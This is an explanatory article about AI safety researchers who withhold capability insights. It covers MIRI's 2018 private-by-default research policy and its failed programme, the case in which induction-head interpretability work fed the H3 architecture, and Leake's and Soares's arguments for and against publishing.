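# AI safety researchers who withhold capability insights

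## What is withheld, from whom, and why safety research produces it

Researchers who work on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe sometimes see a way to make it more capable. They then have to decide whether to write the idea up, mention it to colleagues, test it, or leave it alone. Some of those who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe have chosen to keep such ideas to themselves. The best-known group to do so is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which made most of its research private by default in 2018. Researchers disagree about whether withholding ideas does any good, and the question is hard to settle because outsiders cannot inspect the withheld ideas and many of the people who could describe them have promised not to.

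Capabilities are what an AI system can do, as distinct from whether it does what its makers intend. A capability insight is an idea that would help someone build a more capable system, or build one at lower cost. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, supplied the usual term for dangerous knowledge. It defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". An untested capability insight may be wrong, in which case it is not an information hazard and withholding it protects no one. The paper also distinguished data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea creates a risk even without details. For example, the idea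 of making a bomb from a fission reaction might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Capability insights are often idea hazards, because a team that already has the computers and engineers may need only a one-sentence description.

On LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of this debate, "infohazard" had also come to mean information that harms whoever hears it, like a spoiler for a novel. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected to the double use in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (2022). He imagined a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing it might even benefit the average person, but society would rather nobody knew. Yudkowsky eventually settled on the name "exfohazard" for such information. In *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* (2023), Ruthenis defined an exfohazard as information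 that is safe for an individual to know but dangerous once it is widely known, and gave AI capability insights as the chief example. People who talk about AI infohazards still often mean exfohazards.

### Why safety research yields capability insights

Engineers decide how a neural network learns, but they do not decide what it learns and cannot easily tell afterwards. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the network's internal workings. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) expect this work to bring a richer understanding of the model and more reliable control over it. Safety researchers want both, and so does anyone who wants a better product, because knowing why a model fails can help someone correct its behavior or improve its performance.

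*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, is a published example of how this happens. It examined small circuits called induction heads in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The central component of a transformer is attention, which compares each token (a word or part of a word) with the tokens before it. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head finds the earlier A, looks at what came next, and predicts B. The study offered what it called preliminary and indirect evidence that circuits like this account for most of a large model's ability to pick up patterns from the text it is given.

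Nine months later, a different group, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), used the finding in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to study alternatives to attention that need less computation. The computation attention needs grows with the square of the text's length. State space models carry a running summary forward instead of looking back at every token, so their computation grows almost in proportion to length, but they were worse at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models two toy tasks that drew on the induction-head work. In one, the model reads a sequence of thirty tokens and must recall the token that came straight after a special marker. Attention got 100% right, while two existing state space models got 35.6% and 6.8%, compared with 5% for guessing.

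The failures suggested that the older state space models lacked a way to hold on to a token that followed a particular event and a way to compare tokens across the sequence. Fu and colleagues built a new layer, H3, to do both, and it scored 100% on the marker task. They also measured perplexity on ordinary web text, which is how badly a model predicts the text, so lower is better. H3 reached 21.0, against 20.6 for a transformer of about the same size and 24.0 or worse for the older state space models. A hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer, at 19.6.

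The LessWrong post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), which brought the episode to the forum's attention, called it unlikely that this type of architecture would become the state of the art. A commenter added that, to their knowledge, no real capability advance had come from any such borrowing. Later work makes that judgement look weaker. *Mamba* (2023) tested a later state space model on the same induction-head task and compared it with H3. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes models that replace most attention layers with a successor, Mamba-2, because it is cheaper to run, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the hybrid to 550 billion parameters.

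Still, this does not show how much the induction-head study sped up progress, because state space models already existed and H3 also borrowed from an earlier variant of attention that needs less compute. The interpretability work contributed a diagnosis. Outsiders found the better architecture after reading the paper; as far as the published record shows, Anthropic's researchers had not found one themselves. A safety researcher who asked only whether they had discovered a way to strengthen AI would have answered no and published.

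Methods for steering a model raise the same difficulty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes models more helpful and more commercially valuable. Anthropic noted in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that the safety community often debates whether the technique "really" was safety research, and answered that it was. A newer tool is the steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state to push it towards a concept such as honesty. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) builds on a finding by Sinii and colleagues that small trained vectors can match the performance of fully tuned models while every other weight stays fixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, covers vectors that go in front of the input and help a model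 with complex mathematical problems without changing its weights.

People disagree about whether such cases are typical. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) argued that a better understanding of networks often suggests new ways to advance capabilities, but they found no general answer to the question in their title. One commenter on the post went further, calling it "all one tech tree" because understanding a network improves the ability to align it and the ability to strengthen it in rough proportion. The commenter compared this to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs. On that view, interpretability was harmless in 2023 only because it did not yet work well. Another commenter thought that people who aren't trying to improve training performance are unlikely to do so by accident, since many others try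 on purpose and find it hard. H3 partly supports both views. It shows that interpretability research can lead to capability gains, but the team behind it was looking for those gains.

### Acts of withholding and their audiences

A reading guide by Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, lists three ways to handle risky information: develop it without sharing it, share it with a chosen few, or avoid developing it at all. An unpublished result can remain in an organisation's files along with the experiments behind it, and somebody may one day check it. If a researcher never mentioned or tested an idea, the only evidence for it is the researcher's word. Researchers who withhold the most therefore tend to make the claims that are hardest to check.

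It also matters whether an idea is withheld from the public, rival labs, the researcher's employer or the researcher's own team, since an idea hidden from one may easily reach another. Anthropic is a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models. It wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that this research improves the models it works with. Under such a policy, the public never sees the idea, but a frontier lab has it from the start because its own staff thought of it.

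For a safety team inside a lab, the narrower question is whether its findings will help the colleagues who build the models. In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one person guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team felt a lot of pressure to produce insights useful for capabilities work. Another said they would be surprised to learn of any strong, top-down pressure of that sort. Neither offered evidence from inside the company.

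A researcher who shares a capability insight only with colleagues may still see it reach a rival lab, because colleagues change jobs. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from the data firm Zeki, which tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who had left Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, over the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. There is no comparable count of the insights they took with them.

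Even a small circle of trusted colleagues can leak an idea without meaning harm. Ruthenis worries that a colleague may find the supposed exfohazard preposterous, and so feel free to refute it in a public post. Ruthenis proposes that the listener keep quiet regardless, unless they already knew the idea or later reached it through their own research. Bostrom warned that conspicuous secrecy is also risky, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable and try harder to find it.

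### Trade secrets and unreleased models

Companies also withhold research for commercial reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Nolan, DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers so that competitors would not benefit from them. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

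Bostrom calls the danger that such rules guard against an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that another firm obtains one's knowledge and gains ground with it. A company guarding against this risk wants to use the idea first, whereas a safety researcher who fears the idea wants nobody to use it yet, including their own employer. These motives can mix. Anthropic gave safety as its reason for not publishing capabilities work, but not publishing also protected whatever lead that work had given it. An outsider cannot tell the reason just from knowing that a result went unpublished, and a better clue is whether the people who hold the idea are building with it.

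Withholding a finished model is different from withholding the insights used to build it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios in November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released to the public. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. The company already knows how to build the model, so withholding it limits who can use it but leaves the knowledge with the people best placed to build the next one.

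Withholding a model also doesn't keep everything about it secret. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Bostrom pointed out in 2011 that just showing something is possible can make others more likely to replicate it. Rivals now know that a system this capable is possible, even if no one outside Anthropic ever gets to use it.

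### Differential progress and the positions in dispute

Much of the argument over publishing is about differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than capabilities, whatever the absolute speed of either. In 2023 Anthropic said one of its key goals was to "differentially accelerate this safety work", and Hobbhahn and Chan likewise asked whether interpretability findings can increase capabilities faster than alignment. If an idea would bring dangerous AI forward by a month and the means of controlling it forward by a year, a researcher judging by differential progress should publish it. A researcher who doubts that the means of control will ever be adequate, and therefore values each month of delay for its own sake, would withhold it. These numbers are invented, and a researcher with a real idea has to guess them.

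Researchers hold three positions on withholding capability insights. Some would withhold them as a rule, as MIRI did. Others would decide case by case, and Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, wrote an internal policy for doing so. The rest would publish because they expect openness to help safety more than it helps capabilities. They disagree about whether the ideas that safety researchers withhold would matter to anyone building AI, how long one person can delay others by withholding an idea, and what that person loses by doing so.

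## MIRI's policy of keeping research private by default

MIRI was cautious about publishing long before it had a written policy. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until early 2013, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. The founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as they could because they assumed that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what it called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for humanity.

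### Secrecy before 2018

For some years MIRI planned to build a powerful AI system itself. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a post by someone who had argued with Yudkowsky about the plan at the time, describes it as a plan from around 2013 to build a "world-altering Friendly AI". A group with that plan has a reason to keep its research from competitors. In *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, a LessWrong thread from the Singularity Institute years, a commenter said Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work he thought relevant to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The commenter named secrecy and trouble with recruiting as the big issues.

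In a 2013 comment thread, a reader thanked MIRI for describing one of its research problems and supposed that it considered a lot of its other work too dangerous to describe. Someone who seems to have been an insider replied that it wasn't a lot, and that as far as they knew, no existing knowledge was imminently dangerous. They explained that MIRI kept research private to build up a long-term lead for friendly-AI projects over other AGI projects, which it could not do if it shared every line of research until it became dangerous.

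This reasoning is about the lead that many harmless ideas add up to, so nobody has to show that a particular idea is harmful. MIRI wanted to use the ideas first, which is close to how a company thinks about trade secrets. Another commenter doubted that secrecy could work, because people and information move around too much. They wrote that a group can hide a small, self-contained secret but not a large body of knowledge that still needs active development.

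In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, who then assessed charities for donors, asked MIRI's leaders whether they should be thinking mainly about building their own friendly AI "rather than putting out public goods", according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*. The answer matters for publishing because an organisation that aims to produce public goods has to release them.

In these years MIRI decided case by case whether to publish its results. One staff member, asked about secrecy, said such choices had to be made that way and mentioned a meeting the following week with Yudkowsky and a few others about a single piece of research. Two results are known to have gone through some such check. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, by Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, quotes board member Anna Salamon on both. One was logical induction, a method for giving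 sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as a claim about a digit of pi that no one has computed. Salamon recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although it involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

Salamon's "even more extreme example" was timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice, for instance by running a copy of the agent. MIRI released both. Soares remarked in 2018 that machine learning researchers weren't "running around using" logical induction or a successor to timeless decision theory, so the feared effect had not appeared. These cases suggest MIRI tended to worry too much, but they are a biased sample because outsiders only know about the results MIRI released.

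### The research MIRI began in 2017

The policy developed around a new research programme, which MIRI started in 2017 from ideas by Soares, Yudkowsky and a colleague, Benya Fallenstein. Its most ambitious part was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method by which nearly all modern AI systems learn. In gradient descent, a program measures the error in a network's output, slightly adjusts each of the network's internal numbers to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The resulting system may work very well without anyone understanding how. MIRI wanted new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent and alignable from the start.

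In the other, related strands, the researchers hoped to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent without going back to the hand-written rules of older AI, and they wanted to turn some of the deeper alignment problems into software experiments. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares would not describe the technical details.

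Soares said that the new methods were not meant to beat machine learning on speed or cost, and would not be recognizing pictures of cats any time soon, but that they were meant to be as broadly applicable as gradient descent, the method behind modern AI. If MIRI had found a workable alternative that was equally general, it would have been an important capability insight whatever MIRI intended, so MIRI's caution is easier to understand here than in the case of logical induction.

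MIRI called the goal of this research "deconfusion". Soares defined it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", and gave infinity as an example. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not say clearly what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can because later mathematicians clarified the concepts. Soares thought that people's concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" were still similarly confused when applied to AI, and that nobody could safely aim a very powerful system without clearer ones.

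### The announcement and its reasons

MIRI published the policy on 22 November 2018. From then on, most results would stay "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", and MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific safety benefit. Researchers therefore needed a reason to publish, whereas in most of computer science they publish unless somebody objects. Even a result that seemed harmless would stay private if it had no particular use for safety.

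Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction yet to concerns about dangerous research. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told the outlet that the policy seemed useful, if only because it "generates data for the community" about what happens when an organisation does this. OpenAI had already stated in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

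Soares gave five reasons. He said he was describing how he thought about the decision, not offering an argument that should persuade any rational person in his position.

MIRI expected AGI to be a likely cause of human extinction and did not know how long it had, so it wanted to spend its time on research.

MIRI also thought its unfinished ideas were of little use to anyone else. Soares compared them to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his many discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations. Most practical scientists could wait for the equations, and Soares thought most AI researchers could likewise wait until MIRI's understanding had settled. He added that people who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them.

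Soares also expected MIRI to reach the critical insights sooner if its researchers didn't have to write for a wide audience or justify their intuitions to it. He compared them to start-up founders who find it easier to concentrate while their company is in "stealth mode".

He raised the danger only after that, saying that deconfusion might lead to capability insights and that researchers could think more freely if they didn't have to worry about this. Even where the fear turned out to be silly, the policy let a cautious researcher talk to a colleague about an idea first and examine it for possible harm only if someone wanted to release it, instead of examining it before mentioning it at all.

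Short accounts of the policy tend to mention only the danger of sharing research. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, for example, gives the purpose as preventing misuse or risks from spreading sensitive work. But the other reasons, which are haste, the low value of rough notes and the effort of writing up results, would also apply to a group with nothing dangerous to hide. MIRI's silence about a result therefore does not necessarily mean that it considers the result dangerous. In 2018 Soares mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns how an AI system could trust a successor that it builds. MIRI was willing to release this result, and Soares said a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", because he wasn't putting much time into writing papers. MIRI's review of 2018, published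 the next year, still listed the paper as forthcoming.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares described two ways successful deconfusion might turn out, each with an analogy from mathematics, to explain why he could not tell in advance which ideas were dangerous.

Interval arithmetic is a way of keeping track of rounding errors. A computer usually stores a number as a single value with limited precision. In interval arithmetic, it stores a lower and an upper bound, and every operation returns new bounds. If a number lies between 2 and 2.1, its square root lies between about 1.414 and 1.450, so anyone who uses the result knows how wrong it could be. Developing this method took careful thought about computation, but discovering it doesn't risk speeding up the calculations that neural networks depend on. Soares said that if alignment insights are like this, and make AI safer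 without making it stronger, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

Probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to reason about their methods, although probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. An alignment insight of this type would look harmless when published, but other people would later use it to advance capabilities in ways the discoverer had not foreseen. Soares thought it "much less clear" that publishing would do good in that case.

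He also thought nobody could reliably tell which case they were in, because it is hard to predict what other ideas a new concept will lead to. He concluded that MIRI should be conservative and expect delays, possibly very long ones, while it worked out what an insight might lead to.

The analogy with probability theory is a weaker argument for caution than it may seem, because centuries passed between the beginnings of probability theory and the first neural networks. People who expect AGI within decades have little reason to fear an insight that would take anything like that long to affect capabilities. But insights can affect capabilities much sooner. Fu and colleagues drew on Anthropic's induction-head study within nine months, although that study concerned the architecture that the whole industry was already using, whereas MIRI's programme was meant to replace the industry's methods.

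Soares accepted a version of this point. If existing deep learning was already close to AGI, he wrote, MIRI's foundational work was less likely to influence capabilities research, because others would not have time to build on it. Most of the work's value would then come from whatever applied directly to deep learning systems. On this view, publishing foundational ideas is safer the nearer AGI is. Soares still refused to rely on this argument, because people at MIRI disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive and he did not want to commit to a course of action that was safe only if it was near.

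MIRI has since come to expect AGI sooner. In autumn 2023 it polled most of its researchers, and their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. Its leadership also thought it more plausible than before that someone could build a world-destroying system with few or no further algorithmic advances. By Soares's argument, these changes should have made the older foundational work safer to release. They would have made it riskier to release any idea that directly improved deep learning, since such an idea could do harm without a long chain of later discoveries.

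### The claim that researchers flinch from ideas

The most important practical reason for the policy concerned how researchers thought. According to Soares, many people at MIRI knew in the back of their minds that their work might open a path to stronger AI, so they would "flinch away" from an insight if they had not yet thought through where it could lead. They usually hadn't, because doing so takes a lot of effort. He thought they were avoiding a wide range of ideas, not just a few obviously dangerous ones, and suspected that this range included most of the deep ideas MIRI was looking for.

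He thinks alignment and capabilities are so closely related that many ideas are "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless". A researcher who plans to publish everything can explore only ideas that are certainly safe, while one who is promised privacy can also explore the much larger set that are only probably safe.

As evidence, Soares cited reports from MIRI's researchers, including himself. MIRI had set up closed retreats and rooms where everybody knew that nothing would leave without everyone's active support and a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process". Participants said they thought more freely and that their brainstorming went further and wider.

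I have no reason to doubt that they felt this, but it is thin support for a policy covering a whole organisation.

MIRI did not report how many ideas or results came from the closed sessions, or compare them with anything else. Retreats also differ from ordinary working days in ways other than privacy. Two years later, MIRI (2020) observed that small research retreats seemed to produce unusually good conversations, and guessed that much of their energy came from novelty and a fixed end date. Novelty and a fixed end date would also help at an open retreat.

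Whether researchers flinch from alignment ideas that might help capabilities also depends on what they already believe. Those who think such ideas rarely help capabilities have nothing to flinch from and would gain little from privacy. MIRI had hired people who took the danger very seriously and encouraged them to keep a cautious security mindset, so the policy partly addressed a side effect of MIRI's own culture. It might still have been the right policy for those people.

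### The costs MIRI predicted

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- It would do less to speed up researchers elsewhere, who would no longer get its insights as they came.
- It would get less feedback and fewer ideas from visitors and outside scientists.
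- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would take effort, both socially and in day-to-day logistics.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, and said they were why MIRI had not adopted such a policy years earlier. MIRI planned to work hard on recruitment to make up for some of the harm the policy would do to it. He wasn't very worried about slowing down outside researchers, since he thought few of them were using MIRI's ideas, but he called the lost collaboration with those who were "a real cost". He thought MIRI would probably feel the full effect of the other drawbacks. He still predicted that the policy would bring "a significant net speed-up" in research.

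MIRI aimed to add ten research staff by the end of 2019. When it reviewed 2018, it had added three and thought the most likely total was six to eight. It spent heavily on recruitment in 2018, running eight workshops for computer scientists and hosting nine research interns for an average of about two and a half months each. It is not known how many more people would have applied if MIRI had published its work.

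The policy did not leave MIRI short of money. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, 12% less than in 2017, but it attributed the higher 2017 figure to a cryptocurrency boom, and the policy became public only in the last weeks of 2018. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and roughly $2 million from others, and did not hold its usual winter fundraiser. It spent a little over $7.4 million that year, compared with a budget of $2.1 million in 2017. However, about two-thirds of its 2020 support came from one funder, and its public reports gave small donors little basis for judging its work.

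### The programme fails

MIRI's public statements about the private work became more pessimistic over time. In its 2018 review, MIRI called progress on the new directions "steady and significant", though much slower than it would have liked. In December 2019 it still reported steady progress but said that the concrete results had been disappointing. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's update that the project "has, at this point, largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there.

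Soares did not know why the research had not succeeded, but he named three possibilities: MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI gave up partly because the work was moving too slowly for the time he thought remained. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory.

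This outcome counts against the prediction that secrecy would speed up the research, but doesn't refute it, because the programme might have gone even more slowly in the open, and Soares did not list the policy among the possible causes. The policy did make the cause harder to find, because outside mathematicians and computer scientists who might have been able to judge whether the theory was sound had never seen it. MIRI had predicted that it would lose this kind of feedback. Because the research was kept private, a researcher who sets out today to replace gradient descent with something more transparent may also repeat MIRI's mistakes without knowing it.

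MIRI still published some research under the policy. In the same year it released *Cartesian Frames*, Scott Garrabrant's framework for thinking about agents and their surroundings, and work by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel on how to reason when every hypothesis one can consider may be wrong. A MIRI-funded researcher wrote that the policy did not directly affect them, and that they made most of their work public because they avoided research they thought would increase risk. A defender of the policy wrote that a project could be released without much bureaucracy if everyone on it thought it should obviously be public. MIRI cautioned, though, that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

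### From research to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans. It also supported, on a smaller scale, the 2017 programme and agent foundations, its older theoretical research on how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. Soares led a small research team in 2022 and 2023, but Malo Bourgon, who succeeded him as head of MIRI in October 2023, wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky had not found any new approach that gave them much hope.

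At the start of 2024 Bourgon announced that MIRI's main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. Communication with policymakers and the public would support that aim, and research would probably rank below policy and communication. The public reaction to ChatGPT and to warnings from well-known AI scientists had persuaded MIRI that governments might listen. Bourgon still considered the policy work very unlikely to succeed, but rated it above every other plan he knew of. One colleague disagreed in a note added to the announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength. MIRI closed its agent foundations team the same year.

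In 2018 Soares explained that MIRI was not trying to influence anyone, because many other people were already doing outreach and MIRI's advantage was in research. By 2024 it was putting outreach ahead of research. This change removed much of the original reason for secrecy. An organisation that asks governments to stop the development of advanced AI has to explain its reasons as widely as it can, and if it does less foundational research, it will find fewer insights that need hiding.

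### The withheld results and the policy today

As far as the public record shows, MIRI has never released the technical substance of the 2017 programme or announced an end to the policy. In 2020 it said that it might use some of the theory in another form in future plans, which would be a reason to keep withholding it. In late 2023 a member of its communications staff attributed MIRI's poor record of explaining its research partly to deliberate secrecy, in the past and possibly still, and partly to the difficulty of communicating. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee said that MIRI had adopted "closed-by-default research years ago" because it feared speeding up progress towards superintelligence, but that this was not the reason it did not publish an exhaustive list of its outputs and budget.

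Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether MIRI's unpublished research contains any capability insights. It may include a promising alternative to gradient descent, or only a few years of unsuccessful Haskell code, and the announcement that the programme had failed is consistent with both. The policy also weakened one of the few public checks on MIRI's progress. Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in 2018 in each of five areas, and later scored its published work against those predictions. The published work fell short of his predictions in three areas and exceeded them in none. But MIRI said that more of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, so the scores were not a good guide to its overall progress. It made no such predictions for the following year because it could not foresee what it would disclose.

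Soares wanted to keep the option of sharing findings with selected groups, such as other closed safety teams or a project with a strong commitment to the common good. No group has publicly said that it received findings this way.

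## The case for keeping capability insights private as a rule

MIRI's policy bound only its own staff, and some of the reasons for it, such as the time it takes to write papers, had nothing to do with danger. Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at the agent foundations group Orthogonal, argued for a much broader rule on grounds of danger alone. In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024), Leake asked people on LessWrong to keep ideas about AI to private conversations between trusted alignment researchers.

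### Leake's argument

Leake judges research by differential progress, meaning how much it helps alignment compared with capabilities. Alignment researchers only have to succeed before someone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) without knowing how to align it. Leake thinks ideas about AI almost never help alignment more than they help capabilities.

Far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and they have much more money and equipment, so a public idea mostly reaches people who will use it to build stronger systems. Their job is also easier, because any superintelligence counts as success for them, while alignment researchers have to find one of the few designs that are aligned. Leake thinks any aligned design is only a few changes away from an unaligned one, so someone who copies an alignment method carelessly could end up with a powerful system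 that has the wrong goals. Leake is especially wary of research that makes AI more understandable or more helpful, because a helpful AI will help anyone, including capabilities researchers.

Leake says that because alignment is harder, it also takes more sequential time, meaning time spent on steps that each have to wait for the one before. Adding people does little to speed up this kind of work. If a paper gives both fields the same useful idea, a hundred capabilities teams can work on it at once, while alignment researchers still have to go through their steps in order.

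Leake's weakest claim is that people who focus on alignment may reason better than others and so need fewer outside ideas. Leake gives no evidence for this. A commenter on the post thought alignment researchers probably need outside ideas more, because their work is harder to check. Someone with an idea for a stronger model can train one and see whether it predicts text better, but there is often no such test for an idea about whether a model would deceive its makers, so criticism from other researchers matters more.

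Another commenter used the imbalance in numbers to argue for publishing. Suppose capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers ten to one and the two groups are equally good. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time, capabilities research would speed up by 10% at most, so the help they give it by accident should be smaller still. But if they all stopped publishing, safety research might slow down by half. The half is a guess, but I think the argument for silence has a real gap here. A bigger field has more readers for any published idea, but it also has more ideas of its own, so each new one matters less to it. In reply to a similar point, Leake said that silence helps even if safety researchers' ideas are only reasonably good, rather than unusually good, but that is true only if silence does little harm to alignment research.

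Leake also answers several objections in the post. To people who say an idea is already public, Leake replies that publicity comes in degrees. Hardly anyone has given every published idea the attention it deserves, so pointing to one can still do harm. Even when an idea is mostly out, Leake would rather not make it slightly better known. Leake also thinks it doesn't help to label an idea as frightening, because the label still shows people which ideas are powerful. Researchers who expect to have very little influence should, in Leake's view, still avoid pushing even slightly in the wrong direction.

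Leake admits that solving alignment would be harder if nobody published, but says it would still be possible, and better than a world where people casually post interpretability research. For sharing ideas privately, Leake says there is "currently no infrastructure for this" and suggests that researchers keep their ideas to themselves. Leake says those who find that too difficult should stop thinking about AI and do something else, such as playing a video game. The proposal depends on private conversations between trusted researchers, but it gives researchers who don't already know any such people no way to join in.

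In the comments, Leake described a milder aim, which was to get people to think about whether to publish, since many seemed to do so by default. Leake also thought that some research was usually good to publish, including decision theory and work on what goals an AI should have rather than how to give it those goals. Orthogonal's field largely falls under this exception. The rule would therefore most affect people who study the neural networks that companies are building now.

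### When interpretability should become private

Soares considers interpretability some of the best research that many people can do in small steps. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he still encouraged researchers to keep their work private once they understood AI systems well enough to significantly advance what the best systems can do. He guessed that the field was not yet close to that point and that keeping its research private would hinder its growth. But he expected that if researchers ever learned enough to make a real difference to safety, the field would "start stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us".

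Unlike Leake, Soares had a specific arrangement in mind for the private stage, a network across organisations whose members would share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learned to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. He acknowledged that secrecy slows research. He also thought that anyone who wanted people to keep AI insights private should start with open work aimed directly at capabilities, well before worrying about interpretability.

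Soares's threshold only works if researchers notice when they have reached it, and the induction-head study suggests that they may not. The network might also fail to stay private. A reader of Leake's post argued that a community big enough to compete with the AI companies would be conspicuous enough to attract spies, and that dividing it into compartments small enough to stop leaks would leave too little exchange of ideas to solve alignment.

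A reader of Soares's post thought that people underestimate the downsides of secrecy because they imagine interpretability as a theory that will advance through one big insight. The reader saw it more as a set of tools, which improve through use. Early cars and guns improved through thousands of small changes. So did PyTorch, the free software many researchers use to build neural networks, as its users complained, added options and corrected the documentation. On this view, interpretability succeeds when everyone who uses PyTorch also uses an excellent add-on for looking inside their models. A closed network could write a first version but would have too few users to make it excellent.

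The reader expected such tools to increase capabilities as well, and accepted that. They would prefer a world five years from now where capabilities were six months further along but everyone could easily inspect their own models. Soares's argument is strongest for work that leads to a general idea another lab could use after hearing one sentence, and much weaker for software that needs many people to improve it. The reader conceded that some work fits both descriptions.

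### Advancing capabilities on purpose or as a by-product

Soares's *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (May 2023) called it "highly anti-social" to push the frontier with the current kind of AI. He addressed only people who do so "directly and purposefully for its own sake", not those who do so as a regretted side effect of alignment research. In the comments, he said that he disagreed with how some alignment researchers made this trade-off but was not asking them to stop. Leake makes no such exception, because an idea that helps capabilities more than alignment does the same harm whatever its author intended.

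One commenter saw little point in the request because everyone who read it would consider themselves excused. Soares had already acknowledged that some people who just want to do capabilities research will find a way to call it alignment. He still thought the request was worth making because plenty of others openly push the capabilities frontier.

Readers of the same post disagreed about whether the two kinds of research can be told apart. One said they are entangled because a good interpretability tool is also a debugging tool. Another said researchers can separate them by testing whether a method improves a safety score, such as how well it detects hidden malicious behaviour, and whether it also improves the model's general performance. That test would expose a method that directly makes a model stronger, but it would have missed the induction-head study, which helped capabilities through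 other people's later work.

### Avoiding riskier topics altogether

A researcher can also avoid the problem by choosing different work. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mckernon and Shovelain advised safety researchers to consider topics that have no use for capabilities. They said that those who want to stay in interpretability could move to a safer part of it, and that only those confident that their work does more good than harm should carry on, while being careful about whom they tell.

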